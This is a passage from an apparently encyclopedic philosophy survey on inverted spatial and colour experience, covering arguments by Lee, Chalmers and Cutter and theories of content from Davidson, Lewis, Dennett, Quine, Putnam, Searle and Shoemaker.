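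His argument that such a person is possible starts from a dispute about left and right. On the *absolute view*, a left glove has an intrinsic property that a right glove lacks, and would have it even if it were the only thing in the universe. On the *relational view*, the two gloves are intrinsically alike and differ only in how they relate to other things, such as which hands they fit.

In a thought experiment, a man called Lefty has an exact mirror-image copy called Righty. Both have their eyes closed and are about to look at the same room. The argument, slightly simplified, is as follows.

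1. If everything around Lefty were mirror-reversed, his experience of the room would be left–right reversed compared with his experience of the real room.
2. On the relational view, Lefty in the mirror-reversed surroundings and Righty in the real ones are physically the same situation. In both cases the man and his surroundings are related in the same way, and it makes no difference which of them we think of as reversed.
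3. Situations that are physically the same contain the same experiences.
4. So Righty's experience of the real room is what Lefty's would be of the reversed room.
5. So when Lefty and Righty look at the same room, their experiences are left–right reversed compared with each other.

Lee illustrates this with imaginary creatures whose heads are red on one side and white on the other. When a creature looks at a scene, the scene is printed on its forehead, and its experience depends on which things are printed on which colour. Striped Lefty is red on the left, and Striped Righty is red on the right.

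| Creature | Scene | The bed's image is on | The kite's image is on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped Lefty | bed on the left, kite on the right | red | white |
| Striped Lefty | kite on the left, bed on the right | white | red |
| Striped Righty | bed on the left, kite on the right | white | red |

The last two rows match, so Striped Righty experiences the first scene in the way that Striped Lefty experiences its mirror image.

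Righty does not behave exactly like Lefty at first. He reaches left for things on the left, as Lefty does, but writing and familiar rooms look strange to him because his memories of them are reversed too. He is also left-handed if Lefty is right-handed. With practice he could learn to read and write as Lefty does. Lee thinks this practice would not flip his experience, since a person who can never remember how to unlock the front door may still see left and right normally. If so, Righty would end up behaving like Lefty while his experience remained the reverse of Lefty's.

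The argument has an odd consequence for anyone who is perfectly symmetrical. If a man called Simon has a symmetrical brain, his mirror-image copy is identical to him. By the same reasoning, Simon's experience of a bed on his left must be the same as his experience of a bed on his right.

Yet Simon could walk to the bed in either case. He only needs to turn towards the side its light comes from, which he can do even if his two sides don't differ. He could not say whether the bed was on the left or the right, or whether a sign said "MIT" or "TIM", because he could name a side only if his own two sides differed in some way. But if he saw one sign after the other, he could tell that they were different.

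Simon's movements look like good evidence that he experiences left and right differently, so anyone who accepts the argument has to explain them in some other way. One reply is that a bed on the left and a bed on the right are the same situation for someone whose two sides do not differ. Simon's ability to notice the change from "MIT" to "TIM" is harder to explain. Lee suggests that a defender of the argument may have to say that left–right experience depends on memory. That would weaken the case for inversion, because Righty's experience might then reverse as he formed new memories.

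The absolute view can also lead to inversion. Suppose mirror-image brains have opposite experiences, and experience depends only on the brain. We could then cross over all the nerves to and from Righty's brain so that, when he looked at a room, his brain became an exact mirror image of Lefty's when Lefty looked at the same room. The two men would have opposite experiences but get around equally well. Oddly, the absolute view also makes experience depend on something like which way round the universe is, because a reflection in three dimensions is a rotation through a fourth. Lee considers these two views the only serious options and does not choose between them.

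### Chalmers's three puzzles

The inversion hypothesis is about the phenomenal character of experience and leaves open whether an inverted person is wrong about where things are. Chalmers asks about error directly in *Three Puzzles About Spatial Experience*, where each puzzle describes something that might have been true throughout your life.

- *Reversal:* things that appear to be on your left are really on your right.
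- *Doubling:* everything is twice as big as it appears to be.
- *Stretching:* everything is twice as long in one direction as it appears to be, so that things that look square are really rectangles.

All three illusions could occur for a while. If you doubled in size overnight along with your bed and your house, you wouldn't notice anything until you looked outside and thought the trees had shrunk. The question is whether the illusions could last a lifetime.

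Suppose we fit a newborn baby with devices that reverse all her senses and movements. If this gave her a lifelong illusion, then evolution might have produced a similar reversal in our ancestors. (The image on the retina is already upside down.) If it had, we would all be wrong about left and right, and we seem to have no way of checking. Chalmers therefore worries that anyone who thinks the child misperceives is led to the sceptical view that none of us knows which side is left.

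He admits that this argument is not conclusive, because on several theories of knowledge we can know which side is left without first ruling out the reversal. The possibility of undetected error is also not a refutation here, just as it is not one in the case of Invert and Nonvert. He relies more on a comparison between two planets.

Chalmers imagines a planet, Mirror Earth, where the surroundings are a mirror image of ours and everyone has worn devices that reverse left and right since birth. The two reversals cancel out, so the inhabitants' brains work much as ours do. When a tree is on an inhabitant's right, she has the experience we have when a tree is on our left. Chalmers finds it very plausible that neither she nor we are under an illusion, so that our experience represents the tree as on the left and hers, which has the same phenomenal character, represents it as on the right.

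In both cases, the experience represents the relation that normally causes it. Chalmers calls this view *spatial functionalism*. It applies to space a *covariation theory*, on which a state represents whatever normally causes it. If it is true, a lifelong illusion of reversal is impossible, because it would require an experience that represented one side but was normally caused by things on the other.

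The main alternative is that experiences with the same character present the same relation, whoever has them. A defender of this view must choose between three accounts of Mirror Earth. One population might be wrong, though only luck would make it theirs rather than ours. The two populations might have different experiences despite having similar brains. Or their experiences might present a kind of leftness that nothing really has. Chalmers also points out that most philosophers of physics accept the relational view. If that view is correct, left and right have no distinct natures for an experience to reveal.

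### Doubled and stretched worlds

Chalmers takes the second puzzle from the philosopher Brad Thompson. Doubled Earth is just like Earth except that everything on it is twice as big. Oscar, on Earth, looks at a ruler one metre long, while his counterpart, Doubled Oscar, looks at one two metres long. Their experiences plausibly have the same character, and it would be strange to call either man mistaken. Chalmers concludes that Oscar's experience represents a length of one metre and Doubled Oscar's represents a length of two metres.

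Doubled Oscar could not discover by measuring that he was bigger, because his rulers are bigger too. He is twelve feet tall by our standards, but he measures himself as six. Whether he behaves like Oscar depends on how we describe their behaviour. He reaches twice as far as Oscar if we measure in metres, but equally far if we measure in arm's lengths.

Modern physics rules out an exact Doubled Earth, because the same structures cannot exist at every scale. But people of different sizes exist, and Chalmers thinks we should say the same about them. George Berkeley raised a similar question in the eighteenth century when he supposed that a mite must see its own foot as sizeable.

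Prosser (2011) draws a different lesson from such cases in *Affordances and Phenomenal Character in Spatial Perception*. He thinks the content that fixes an experience's character concerns *affordances*, the ways a subject and a thing can affect each other. Whether a suitcase is heavy in this sense depends on the lifter's strength, so it may be heavy for a child but not for her mother. If spatial experience works like this, Oscar and Doubled Oscar may represent the same thing, perhaps that the ruler is within easy reach. An intentionalist can then say that experiences with the same character have the same content. The view would also connect content more closely with behaviour, since what a ruler affords someone depends on what she can do with it.

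Stretching is a harder case. In El Greco World, which Susan Hurley introduced, everything is twice as long in one fixed direction. A ruler grows as its owner turns it in that direction and shrinks as he turns it back. If he measures a rectangle two metres by one, he finds that each side is one ruler long, so he calls it "square".

Chalmers challenges the common intuition that he misperceives it by describing a copy of Earth that travels past us at 87 per cent of the speed of light. According to special relativity, we would measure its length in the direction of travel as √(1 − 0.87²), or about half, of its length at rest. We would measure a tile that its inhabitants call "square" as a rectangle, and they would measure our square tiles as squashed too. Since neither planet is absolutely at rest, there seems to be no reason to say that only one population perceives shapes correctly.

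An opponent can answer that each tile is square when measured by someone travelling with it, and that both populations' experiences represent this property. Chalmers replies that we do not use the word "square" this way, since physicists say that fast-moving objects really do contract. This reply is not decisive, because how we describe very fast objects may be a poor guide to what experience represents.

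He also considers the suggestion that things in El Greco World look stretched to the people who live there, so that the man correctly sees a rectangle. The man's behaviour counts against this, because he acts and judges as if the sides were equal. If the character of his experience is at all connected to what he does, his experience is like ours of a square.

Chalmers does not claim certainty, because his case against the absolute view is partly empirical and physics could turn out differently. He also allows that some experiences could be mistaken throughout a person's life. If random inputs happened to give someone an orderly stream of experiences, these would have no normal cause to represent. If our spatial experiences get their contents as a system rather than one by one, a few of them may not match their own normal causes.

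Much depends on how far we trust the judgement that both populations perceive correctly. Someone who thinks that experiences with the same character must have the same content will not accept this. For her, it is a serious objection to spatial functionalism that it requires giving up intentionalism in the form that inverted-colour cases challenge. Block's Inverted Earth, a planet with swapped colours, raises a similar problem. It is also unclear what a state represents when its normal cause suggests one content and the behaviour it produces suggests another, as in a case described by Colin McGinn.

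### Cutter's mirror-image twin

The conflict with intentionalism is clearest in a case from Cutter's *A Puzzle About the Experience of Left and Right*. In this case, a distant planet is an exact mirror image of Earth, including its people and their brains. Unlike the inhabitants of Chalmers's Mirror Earth, these people have no reversing devices. You see a flash on the left of a black screen, and your mirror-image twin sees a flash on the right of hers. Cutter finds each of the following claims plausible.

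1. Your experience and your twin's have the same phenomenal character.
2. Either both experiences are veridical or neither is.
3. Your experience is veridical.
4. Any experience with this character is veridical only if there is a flash on the subject's left.

The claims cannot all be true. By claims 1 and 4, your twin's experience is veridical only if there is a flash on her left. The flash is on her right, so her experience is not veridical. By claim 2, yours is not veridical either, which contradicts claim 3.

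Claim 1 may be the least obvious. Cutter argues for it from the relational view, which he supports with an example about letters. We cannot make a "b" coincide with a "d" by sliding it across the page, but we can by lifting it off the page and turning it over. Similarly, we could turn a left hand into a right one by rotating it in a fourth dimension. Since turning something does not change its intrinsic properties, the two hands are intrinsically alike. So you and your twin are physical duplicates in duplicate surroundings, and presumably have experiences with the same character.

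Dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical, probably doesn't offer an easy way out. It allows that physical duplicates may have different experiences, but most dualists think that laws of nature connect brains with experiences, and those laws would presumably give you and your twin experiences of the same kind.

Claim 2 is hard to deny if we accept claim 1. We can even suppose that the whole universe is symmetrical, with your twin in the other half. You and she would then differ only in being two different people, so nothing could make one of you right and the other wrong. That leaves claims 3 and 4.

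If we reject claim 3, your experience of the flash is not veridical. Cutter suggests softening this by giving the experience two contents. The first, which goes with the experience's character, is that the flash stands in a primitive relation of leftness that nothing in our world stands in. The second is that the flash stands in the physical relation that normally causes such experiences. Only the second content is correct. Cutter tentatively prefers this option, though he grants that it leaves us less in touch with the world than we thought.

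Spatial functionalists reject claim 4 by holding that experiences with the same character can represent different sides, which means giving up intentionalism. Cutter also considers three ways to reject the claim without giving up intentionalism.

- Seeing a flash on the left and seeing one on the right might not differ in character at all, apart from their associations and memories. Chalmers leans towards this view. Cutter replies that the difference is obvious when we attend to our experience. He adds that, on this view, your experience would still be veridical if you took the flash to be on your left when it was really on your right.
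- The experience might represent the flash as being near some distinctive part of the body, such as the hand with a wedding ring. But a flash on the left looks different from one on the right even when nothing noticeable distinguishes one side of the body from the other.
- The experience might represent an appearance property of the kind Shoemaker proposed, such as the flash's disposition to cause experiences of this sort in the person seeing it. Both flashes have this disposition, so both experiences can be veridical and have the same content.

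Cutter considers the last of these the best option for an intentionalist who wants to keep claim 3. But it means that the spatial properties experience directly presents depend on the perceiver. He concludes that either intentionalism is false, or these properties are mind-dependent or illusory.

### Whether the twin's experience is inverted

Lee says that a mirror-image copy of you would have inverted experiences, while Cutter says that the copy's experiences would be the same as yours. These claims are compatible because they concern different scenes. Lee's mirror-image counterparts, Lefty and Righty, look at the same room, but Cutter's twin looks at a mirror-reversed screen. On the relational view, both results follow from the principle that reversing a person and her surroundings together makes no difference to her experience.

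| Who is looking | Where the flash is | What her experience is like |
|---|---|---|
| You | on your left | your experience of a flash on the left |
| Your mirror-image twin, at home | on her right | your experience of a flash on the left |
| Your mirror-image twin, visiting Earth | on her left | your experience of a flash on the right |

Cutter's puzzle is about the twin at home, while Lee's argument is about the twin visiting Earth, where she would see our signs as mirror writing and reach for most things with her left hand. An observer could easily tell her apart from you at first, but the difference would shrink as she adapted.

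### Whether behaviour can rule out inversion or error

Behaviour can rule out a partial inversion, because an inversion confined to vision disrupts movement at first and may still show in speech or reading later. Testing more kinds of behaviour leaves fewer partial inversions possible.

A complete and lifelong inversion would leave no such signs if the person had also acquired the usual habits, so we could judge only by how likely inversion was to begin with. On Lee's relational argument, a person whose whole body was a mirror image of the usual kind would not need any crossed nerves to be inverted, so inversion may be less unlikely than it would be if many nerves had to be crossed. Lee has heard that some left-handed people have brains that are roughly mirror images of the normal sort, and says that a supporter of the argument could take this as anatomical evidence of inversion. But if Chalmers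 is right that left and right experiences differ only in their associations, there may be no such inversion to find.

Whether behaviour can rule out lifelong spatial error depends on what determines the content of experience. If experiences with the same character must present things as being on the same side, two people could behave alike while one of them was always wrong, and we could not tell which from how skilfully they reached for things. On spatial functionalism, by contrast, behaviour can be evidence against lifelong error. Someone who reaches accurately for thousands of things in new places almost certainly has visual states that depend on where those things are. Those states then have a normal cause, which on Chalmers's theory is what they represent. Her success therefore makes it very unlikely that her experiences result from random inputs, one of the few kinds of lifelong error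 that the theory allows.

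## Speech and interpretation as evidence of content

Besides reaching and walking, Invert talks. She says that ripe plums look violet to her and lemons look yellow, and she can discuss dyes and sunsets with Nonvert for hours without a misunderstanding. Philosophers have used such facts in two ways to argue that her states have the same contents as Nonvert's.

The *argument from interpretability* concerns everything she says and does.

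1. A subject's contents are those that the best interpretation of her words and deeds gives her.
2. The best interpretation makes her words and beliefs mostly true and her actions mostly reasonable.
3. To do this for Invert, an interpretation must give her the same colour contents as Nonvert.
4. So Invert has the same colour contents as Nonvert.

The *argument from shared language* relies on what she says about her own experience.

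1. Looking at a plum, Invert sincerely says, "That looks violet."
2. She means by "violet" what the rest of us mean.
3. She knows how things look to her.
4. So the plum looks violet to her, as it does to Nonvert.

### Davidson's radical interpretation

The argument from interpretability needs a theory that connects content with interpretation. The best known comes from the philosopher Donald Davidson. In the essays collected in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001), he asks how someone could understand a speaker of a wholly unknown language. The interpreter can observe which sentences the speaker accepts as true and in what circumstances. But whether she accepts a sentence depends on both what it means and what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If she accepts "Blick" whenever she sees a plum, "Blick" might mean that something violet is there. It might also mean that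 something yellow is there, if she believes that plums are yellow.

Davidson's solution is the *principle of charity*. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into a principle of coherence, by which the interpreter assumes that the speaker's beliefs are largely consistent, and a principle of correspondence, by which he assumes that they are largely correct by his own standards. He therefore takes the circumstances in which she regularly accepts a sentence to be the circumstances in which it is true. This is only roughly right, because the same passing rabbit may cause different beliefs in the two of them. So he looks for the interpretation that makes the speaker most intelligible overall, rather than judging each sentence separately, and attributes errors to her where he can best explain them, for example by poor light.

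Suppose Invert makes a hundred remarks about the colours of fruit in good light. All of them are true if her colour words have their usual meanings, but false if the words mean the opposite hues, and nothing about the circumstances would explain the errors. The principle of charity therefore supports the usual meanings, however her eyes and brain work. Davidson holds that two people mean the same by their sentences if the same things and events systematically cause them to believe those sentences, even if their neural networks differ greatly.

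On Davidson's view, an actual interpreter tries to find out what Invert believes and may get it wrong. But Davidson also says that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs "is all there is to learn". The facts available to such an interpreter therefore settle what Invert means and believes, and these facts include the causes of her beliefs as well as her behaviour.

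*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes how Davidson uses the constraints on a successful interpreter to draw conclusions about thought itself, for example that only creatures in communication with others can think. Such inferences need care, because an assumption that an interpreter has to make may still be false. A detective, for example, may be unable to begin without assuming that most witnesses are honest, even though they may not be.

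Davidson tries to close the gap by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would cause the speaker to accept any sentence. Using charity, this interpreter would find the speaker mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. Since those standards are correct, the speaker would be mostly right. The argument assumes that charity would still lead an all-knowing interpreter to the truth. A philosopher who thinks that Invert's contents depend on hidden facts about her brain will reply that such an interpreter should look at those facts instead of relying on charity.

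Davidson's conclusion, even if we grant it, is only about belief. He thinks that to perceive that it is snowing is to be caused by the snow, through one's senses and in the right way, to believe that it is snowing. Sensations help to cause such beliefs but do not determine their contents. If that is all there is to perceiving, Invert cannot be wrong about anything once her beliefs are true. But the men who wore inverting glasses in Frankfurt said that the street looked upside down to them, although they did not believe that it was. So charity, like success semantics, leaves open the possibility that Invert has true beliefs about plums but experiences that misrepresent them. Extending charity to experiences would exclude this possibility, but the glasses give us a reason not to, since the men were perfectly intelligible even though their experiences misrepresented the street.

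### Lewis and the facts that determine content

David Lewis proposed a different version of radical interpretation in 1974. He imagined that we know all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including those about his brain, and have to work out from them what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

Lewis's principle of charity requires us to interpret Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, given his evidence and upbringing. His beliefs need not be mostly true. If his teachers lied to him about history, the best interpretation will give him false beliefs about history, because those are the reasonable ones for him to have. Two further principles require that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, and that he generally be truthful in his own language.

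Lewis explained that he was asking how the physical facts determine Karl's beliefs, not how we could discover them. On his theory, the facts settle the contents according to these principles, and the interpreter is a device for stating the principles. Because the physical facts include facts about the brain, Lewis's starting point also allows two people who behave alike to differ in content.

It is less clear that his principles would distinguish Invert from Nonvert. Invert's actions are reasonable given the same beliefs and desires as Nonvert's. What she ought to believe about plums depends on what counts as her evidence. If her evidence is the plums she has seen, she ought to believe that they are violet. If her evidence is how they have looked to her, we can't apply the principle until we know how they look to her, which is what we were trying to find out.

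### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the *intentional stance* has beliefs. To take this stance towards something is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. We can predict that a chess computer will protect its queen without knowing anything about its circuits, and people predict chatbots' replies in much the same way.

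As Davidson describes the theory, beliefs are patterns in behaviour that an observer can see from the intentional stance. The patterns are real but abstract, like centres of gravity. An interpreter therefore discovers that the behaviour has a certain pattern. But two interpreters might attribute substantially different beliefs to the same person, and each might predict some of her behaviour better than the other does. Dennett thinks nothing would then show which interpreter had described her real beliefs, so interpretation settles the contents of her beliefs only as far as the patterns in her behaviour do.

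Davidson has two objections. First, the same beliefs and desires can lead to different predictions, depending on one's theory of how people act on them, so two attributions can yield different predictions without conflicting. Second, beliefs have causes and effects, but a centre of gravity does not, because forces act on the body itself. He concludes that although a person may exhibit a pattern, her beliefs cannot be that pattern.

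The usual interpretation of Invert and the one that swaps red and green in both her beliefs and her desires predict the same choices of tomato, so prediction alone gives no reason to prefer the usual one. Dennett can exclude the swapped interpretation because he asks what she *ought* to believe, given her senses and needs. He therefore also relies on a form of charity.

A different objection concerns step 1 of the argument from interpretability. Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous stored list. He said it would have the intelligence of a toaster. In *Introduction*, an overview of Block's work, Pautz and Stoljar suggest that this case refutes both Davidson's and Dennett's theories of belief. If they are right, a subject can be easy to interpret and yet have no beliefs. Lewis can more easily avoid the objection, because the physical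 facts in his account include how the machine produces its replies.

### A permutation in a world of three things

Quine and the American philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that if one interpretation makes everything a speaker says come out true or false as it should, at least one other will too.

In a simple example, the world contains only a plum, a lemon and a lettuce, which the speaker calls "Ann", "Bob" and "Cy". The lettuce is the biggest and the plum the smallest. A *permutation* is a rule that sends each thing in the world to a thing in the world, with exactly one thing sent to each. Ours swaps the plum and the lemon and sends the lettuce to itself. We get a new interpretation by replacing each thing that the speaker's names and predicates apply to with the thing the permutation sends it to.

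| Expression | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ann" | the plum | the lemon |
| "Bob" | the lemon | the plum |
| "Cy" | the lettuce | the lettuce |
| "is violet" | true of the plum | true of the lemon |
| "is yellow" | true of the lemon | true of the plum |
| "is green" | true of the lettuce | true of the lettuce |
| "is bigger than" | lettuce and lemon; lettuce and plum; lemon and plum | lettuce and plum; lettuce and lemon; plum and lemon |

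"Ann is violet" is true on the usual interpretation because the plum is violet. It is also true on the permuted interpretation, where "Ann" names the lemon and "is violet" is true of the lemon. "Bob is violet" is false on both. "Bob is bigger than Ann" is true on both, since the permuted list for "is bigger than" includes the plum followed by the lemon.

This reinterpretation preserves the truth value of every sentence. Let π(*a*) be the image of a thing *a*. A name that stood for *a* now stands for π(*a*), and a predicate *F* that was true of certain things is now true of their images. No two things have the same image, so π(*a*) is one of the images of the *F* things exactly when *a* was one of the *F* things. Sentences that combine a name with a predicate therefore keep their truth values. So do "everything is *F*" and "something is *F*", because everything is the image of something. Sentences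 built from these with "and", "or" and "not" keep their truth values too.

If someone paints the plum yellow, "Ann is yellow" becomes true on the usual interpretation, but it would stay false on the other one if we kept the lists in the table. We therefore apply the permutation again in each possible situation, so that "is yellow" is always true of the images of whatever is yellow in that situation. The plum and the lemon are now both yellow, so both of their images are on the new list and "Ann is yellow" is true on the other interpretation too. Putnam used this method in 1981 to construct an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world, although every sentence about cats is true in the same possible situations as before. Davidson's example is a speaker who says that Rome is a city in Italy. We can take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome if we also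 take "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities.

A speaker accepts or rejects whole sentences, and these interpretations give every sentence the same truth condition, so nothing she says can favour one of them. The permuted interpretation therefore doesn't make anybody wrong. In this it differs from the hypothesis that Invert sees plums as yellow, which gives her experience a different accuracy condition from Nonvert's, one that the plum does not meet. The permuted interpretation still limits how precisely speech can show *which things and properties* a person's thoughts are about, even when we know exactly what would make those thoughts true.

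Davidson accepts this limit and thinks it is harmless. We can give a weight in pounds or kilograms without concluding that weights are unreal or that only one scale is right, although mixing the scales leads to mistakes. He thinks two interpretations can likewise describe the same facts about a speaker's thoughts.

He also accepts a second kind of indeterminacy, which does affect truth values. He reports that he often called things green that other people called blue, always over the same range of shades. Perhaps he was wrong about their colours, or perhaps he used "green" a little differently. We can accommodate either account by adjusting the rest of the interpretation, and there may be no way to decide between them. The same choice arises for the people who disagree about which light is unique green, but not for Invert, because she applies colour words to the same things as everyone else.

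### Causes, naturalness and Putnam's reply

Many philosophers find it incredible that "Ann" might just as well name the lemon. One reply is that "Ann" names the plum because the plum, not the lemon, caused the speaker to start using the name. This is the simplest form of a causal theory of content.

Lewis gave another reply. In 1974 he had written that if all the known constraints on interpretation allowed two perfect solutions, this would prove only that we had not yet found all the constraints. In the 1980s he added the constraint that, other things being equal, a word has the more *natural* of its possible meanings. Some properties are more natural than others, in that the things that share them really resemble each other. Being violet is more natural than being the image of a violet thing under some permutation, so this constraint counts against the permuted interpretation.

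Putnam answered that such a constraint is just more theory. If we add the sentence "A name refers to whatever causes its use" to the speaker's language, we can reinterpret "refers" and "causes" by the same permutation as the rest of the language, and it will also be true on the permuted interpretation. The same goes for a sentence about naturalness.

Lewis replied that Putnam had misunderstood the constraint. It requires the interpretation to fit the actual causes and natural properties, rather than to make our *statement* about causes or naturalness come out true. Similarly, a passport photograph must resemble its owner, and writing "this resembles its owner" on the back doesn't make it do so. Lewis seems right, and if so, the permutation shows that something other than the truth values of sentences must determine reference, not that reference is indeterminate. But Lewis still has to give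 a reason to think that reference depends on causes or naturalness.

Naturalness does not help much with Invert, however. It counts against strange, artificial properties, but yellow is as natural as violet. To show that her experience of a plum doesn't present it as yellow, we have to appeal to causes or to charity.

### Searle's appeal to what he knows he means

Quine drew a stronger conclusion from cases like these. He imagined a linguist who hears a speaker say "Gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The linguist can translate this as "rabbit", but also as "undetached rabbit part" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", if she adjusts her translations of other words to match. Quine thought there is no fact about which translation is correct. Hossein Khani, in *Quine and First-Person Authority*, distinguishes this from the ordinary problem that several theories in physics may fit all the evidence.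 One of those theories could still be true, whereas Quine held that even all the physical facts would not make one translation correct. Quine also held that "radical translation begins at home", so the same is true of one's own words.

In *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person*, Searle (2010, first published 1987) traces this result to Quine's behaviourist assumptions and argues against them. On these assumptions, the objective part of meaning consists only of dispositions to make certain sounds when the nerve endings are stimulated.

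1. If meaning consisted only of such dispositions, there would be no difference for me between meaning *rabbit* and meaning *rabbit stage*.
2. But there is a difference, and I know that there is, because I know what I mean.
3. So meaning does not consist only of such dispositions.

Searle thus argues that Quine's conclusion refutes its own starting point. He adds that if Quine were right, we could not even understand his thesis, because we would recognise no real difference between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage".

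Gregory, in *Indeterminacy and the Data of Introspection*, defends Quine against both points. A follower of Quine can agree that "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" differ, because choosing one over the other requires a translator to make different choices elsewhere, for instance about plurals and about when two things are the same. This difference holds within each scheme of translation, but it does not follow that either expression has a fixed reference outside all of them. Gregory suggests that when Searle looks inward, he finds his own disposition to take the words of his mother tongue at face value. On a similar account in *Quine's Indeterminacy* (2014), when Quine says that Smith's word "rabbit" refers to rabbits, he means only that a correct scheme of translation can pair Smith's word with Quine's own word "rabbit". When we interpret our own words, the pairing is automatic.

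Davidson agrees with Searle that a speaker knows he means Rome by "Rome" and not an area 100 miles to the south. But Davidson thinks this knowledge shows only that the speaker cannot substitute one expression for the other. A permutation preserves all such differences. In the world of three things, "Ann" and "Bob" name different things on both interpretations, so knowing that they differ does not rule out either interpretation. If a speaker tries to rule one out by saying "'Ann' names the plum", we can reinterpret that sentence too.

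Searle could reply that he has a thought about a rabbit as well as a sentence. It seems far more certain that this thought is about rabbits than that meaning consists only of dispositions to make sounds, which is a good reason to look for further facts that determine meaning. But this doesn't give anyone else a way to find out what he means. Invert can say the same about her own words, insisting that she knows she means violet by "violet" and not yellow, and so can Nonvert.

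### Whether Invert knows how plums look to her

The argument from shared language depends on two assumptions, that Invert means what we mean by "violet" and that she knows how things look to her. Davidson's account of self-knowledge supports the first assumption and some of the second. In his example, a speaker cannot tell a porcupine from an echidna and calls both "porcupines". Because of how the speaker learned the word, it refers only to porcupines, and that is also what he thinks it refers to. So he knows what he means even though he cannot reliably pick out porcupines. Invert likewise learned "violet" from violet things, and she can know what she means by it without comparing her experiences with anyone else's.

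However, Davidson's explanation covers what people mean, believe, want and intend. Nobody could interpret a speaker who did not generally know what she meant, but this does not show that a speaker cannot be wrong about what her experience represents. When Invert says that the plum looks violet, she is right in what Littlejohn called the doxastic sense, which concerns only what she would believe if she trusted her eyes. But if she is reporting the content of her experience, a philosopher who thinks that she misperceives will say that her report is false as well. He must then hold that she has been wrong all her life about the colours her experiences present. This is possible, but it makes his view less attractive.

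### Appearance properties

On Sydney Shoemaker's theory, we can accept the whole argument from shared language and still deny that Invert and Nonvert represent the same things. In the 1990s he proposed that a colour experience represents both an object's colour and an *appearance property*, which we can understand as the object's disposition to cause experiences with a certain phenomenal character.

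Let V be the phenomenal character of Nonvert's experiences of plums, and Y that of her experiences of lemons. On Shoemaker's view, the four experiences have the following contents.

| Who is looking | At what | Colour represented | Appearance property represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonvert | a plum | violet | the disposition to cause V |
| Invert | a plum | violet | the disposition to cause Y |
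| Nonvert | a lemon | yellow | the disposition to cause Y |
| Invert | a lemon | yellow | the disposition to cause V |

Both women speak truly when they say that the plum looks violet, because "violet" is the public name of a colour and both experiences represent that colour. Neither misperceives the plum, since it causes V in people like Nonvert and Y in people like Invert. But the contents of their experiences differ in the last column, so an intentionalist who accepts the theory can reject step 5 of the argument against her view.

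It matters in whom the object is disposed to cause the experience. If any perceiver counts, a plum has both appearance properties, because it is disposed to cause experiences with character V in some people and character Y in others. Suppose a trick of the light gives Nonvert an experience with character Y when she looks at a plum. That experience should misrepresent how the plum normally appears to her, but on this version it presents an appearance property that the plum really has.

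Andy Egan's 2006 version avoids this result. He compared appearance properties to the property of being nearby. A café may be nearby for you but not for your friend in another city, although if you both thought it was nearby, you would be thinking the same thing about it. Similarly, an experience with character Y might present an object as the kind of thing that causes Y *in me*. This is true of lemons when Nonvert has the experience and of plums when Invert has it. Nonvert's experience in the trick light is then mistaken, as it should be.

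When we look at a plum, we seem to see one colour, not a colour together with a disposition, which casts doubt on both versions. Supporters can reply that when a white wall is partly in shadow, the whole wall looks white, yet the shaded part looks different from the rest, so we may already be aware of something besides the wall's colour. Another difficulty is that the theory uses the phenomenal character of experiences to say what they represent, so intentionalists who hoped to explain phenomenal character by content would be explaining it partly by itself.

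If experiences do represent appearance properties, ordinary conversation is poor evidence of which ones they represent. Invert and Nonvert learned their words from the same plums and lemons, and they would use even a special word for "the way plums appear to me" on the same occasions. Speech is much better evidence of a change within one life, as it was for the men in inverting glasses. If a surgeon reversed Nonvert's colour experience overnight, Nonvert might after some years call plums violet again without hesitation, but if her memory was good, she could still say that they had once looked different.

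## Behaviourism and verificationism about content

Even if Invert and Nonvert would behave alike in every possible situation, it does not logically follow that their states have the same content. That conclusion requires a further principle, and philosophers have relied on three that are easy to confuse.

- *The dispositional analysis:* to be in a state with a certain content just is to have certain dispositions to behave. Believing that a tomato is red, for example, is being disposed to call it "red", put it with the strawberries, and so on.
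- *Behaviourism about content:* two subjects cannot differ in what their states represent unless they would behave differently in some possible situation.
- *Verificationism:* a supposed difference between two subjects is meaningless if there is no possible way of telling whether it exists.

The dispositional analysis implies behaviourism about content, but behaviourism about content does not imply the dispositional analysis. Two triangles cannot differ in whether their sides are equal without differing in whether their angles are equal, yet having equal sides is not the same property as having equal angles. Content and behaviour might likewise always go together without being the same thing. Verificationism leaves open how we might tell two subjects apart. If a brain scan could reveal that Invert's experience presents violets as yellow, a verificationist could accept the difference, but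 a behaviourist could not.

An undetectable inversion of phenomenal character does not by itself refute behaviourism about content. Someone who thinks that violets look violet to both women can accept the inversion and still hold that behaviour fixes content.

### The positivists on inverted experience

The logical positivists, a movement centred on Vienna and Berlin in the 1920s and 1930s, held that a factual statement has meaning only if experience could count for or against it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they sometimes used inverted colours as an example of a claim that nobody could verify. The encyclopedia cites Moritz Schlick, the leader of the Vienna Circle, and the English philosopher A. J. Ayer.

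Shoemaker later gave the name *Frege–Schlick view* to the position that we can compare one person's experiences with each other but not with another person's. On this view, it makes no sense to say that violets give Invert the experience that marigolds give Nonvert. This is a problem for intentionalists, because it is meaningful, and usually true, to say that tomatoes look red to other people. A defender of the view must therefore deny that what it is like to see red is simply a matter of something's looking red.

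Two other positivists, Rudolf Carnap and Hans Reichenbach, had a different reason to doubt that colour judgements could be inverted. Schoettle (2009), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Inverted Spectrum*, argues that their main commitment was to *structuralism*, the view that every meaningful claim ultimately describes relations. Reichenbach thought that someone who judges a banana to be yellow is judging only that it resembles things she has seen before. Invert and Nonvert then make the same judgement, because both group the banana with lemons. On this account, the content of their judgements cannot secretly differ, because the judgements have no further content, discoverable or not. The account is less convincing for experience. A person who sees a colour for the first time has nothing to compare it with, yet her experience seems to present what she sees as coloured in some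 way.

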